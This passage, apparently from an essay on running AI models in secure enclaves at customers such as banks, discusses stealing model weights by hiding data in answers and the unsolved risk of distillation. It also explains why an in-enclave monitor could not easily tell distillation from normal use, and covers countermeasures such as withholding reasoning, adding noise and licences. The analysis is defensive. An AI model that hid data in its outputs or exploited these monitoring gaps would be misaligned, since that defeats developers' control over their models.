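Such a module would make it slow to steal the weights by hiding them in its answers. If it produces 5,000 tokens a second and each token can carry two bytes of hidden data, moving 500 gigabytes of weights would take about 19 months. But at that rate the module would produce 432 million tokens of ordinary answers a day, and the bank could use them to train a model that behaves in much the same way. This is called distillation, and Gekker and colleagues consider preventing it an open problem.

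As with a model on a phone, the developer can't watch for distillation as it could in its own cloud. The data guarantee hides the bank's questions, and in Nvidia's design the bank also controls what usage data anyone collects. A monitor inside the TEE could look for suspicious patterns and report only an alarm, which would keep the questions private. But it would be hard for the monitor to distinguish distillation from the normal traffic of a bank that uses the model for everything.

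The developer can make the answers less useful for training by withholding the model's reasoning and the probabilities it assigned to other words. It could also add noise to the answers, but that risks making them worse for honest customers. Beyond these measures, the developer has to rely on a licence that forbids distillation. The licence may deter a bank, which has money and a reputation to lose in court, but a foreign government may be much harder to sue.
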